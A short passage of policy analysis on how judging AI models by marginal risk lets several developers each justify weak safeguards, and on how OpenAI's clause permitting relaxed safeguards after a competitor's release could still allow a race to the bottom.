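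Besides the shifting goalpost, another objection to judging a model by its marginal effect is that several developers can each have a negligible effect while doing a lot of harm together. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards. Each can truthfully argue that adding safeguards to its own model would prevent almost nothing, because attackers would switch to one of the other four. But if all five added safeguards, attackers would have no equally capable unprotected model to switch to.

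OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The last condition slows a race to the bottom but may not prevent one. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attackers and a competitor's stop 50%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then use both as its baseline. The requirement to judge the overall risk is a better protection, provided OpenAI considers how other companies are likely to respond as well as the immediate effect of its own change.
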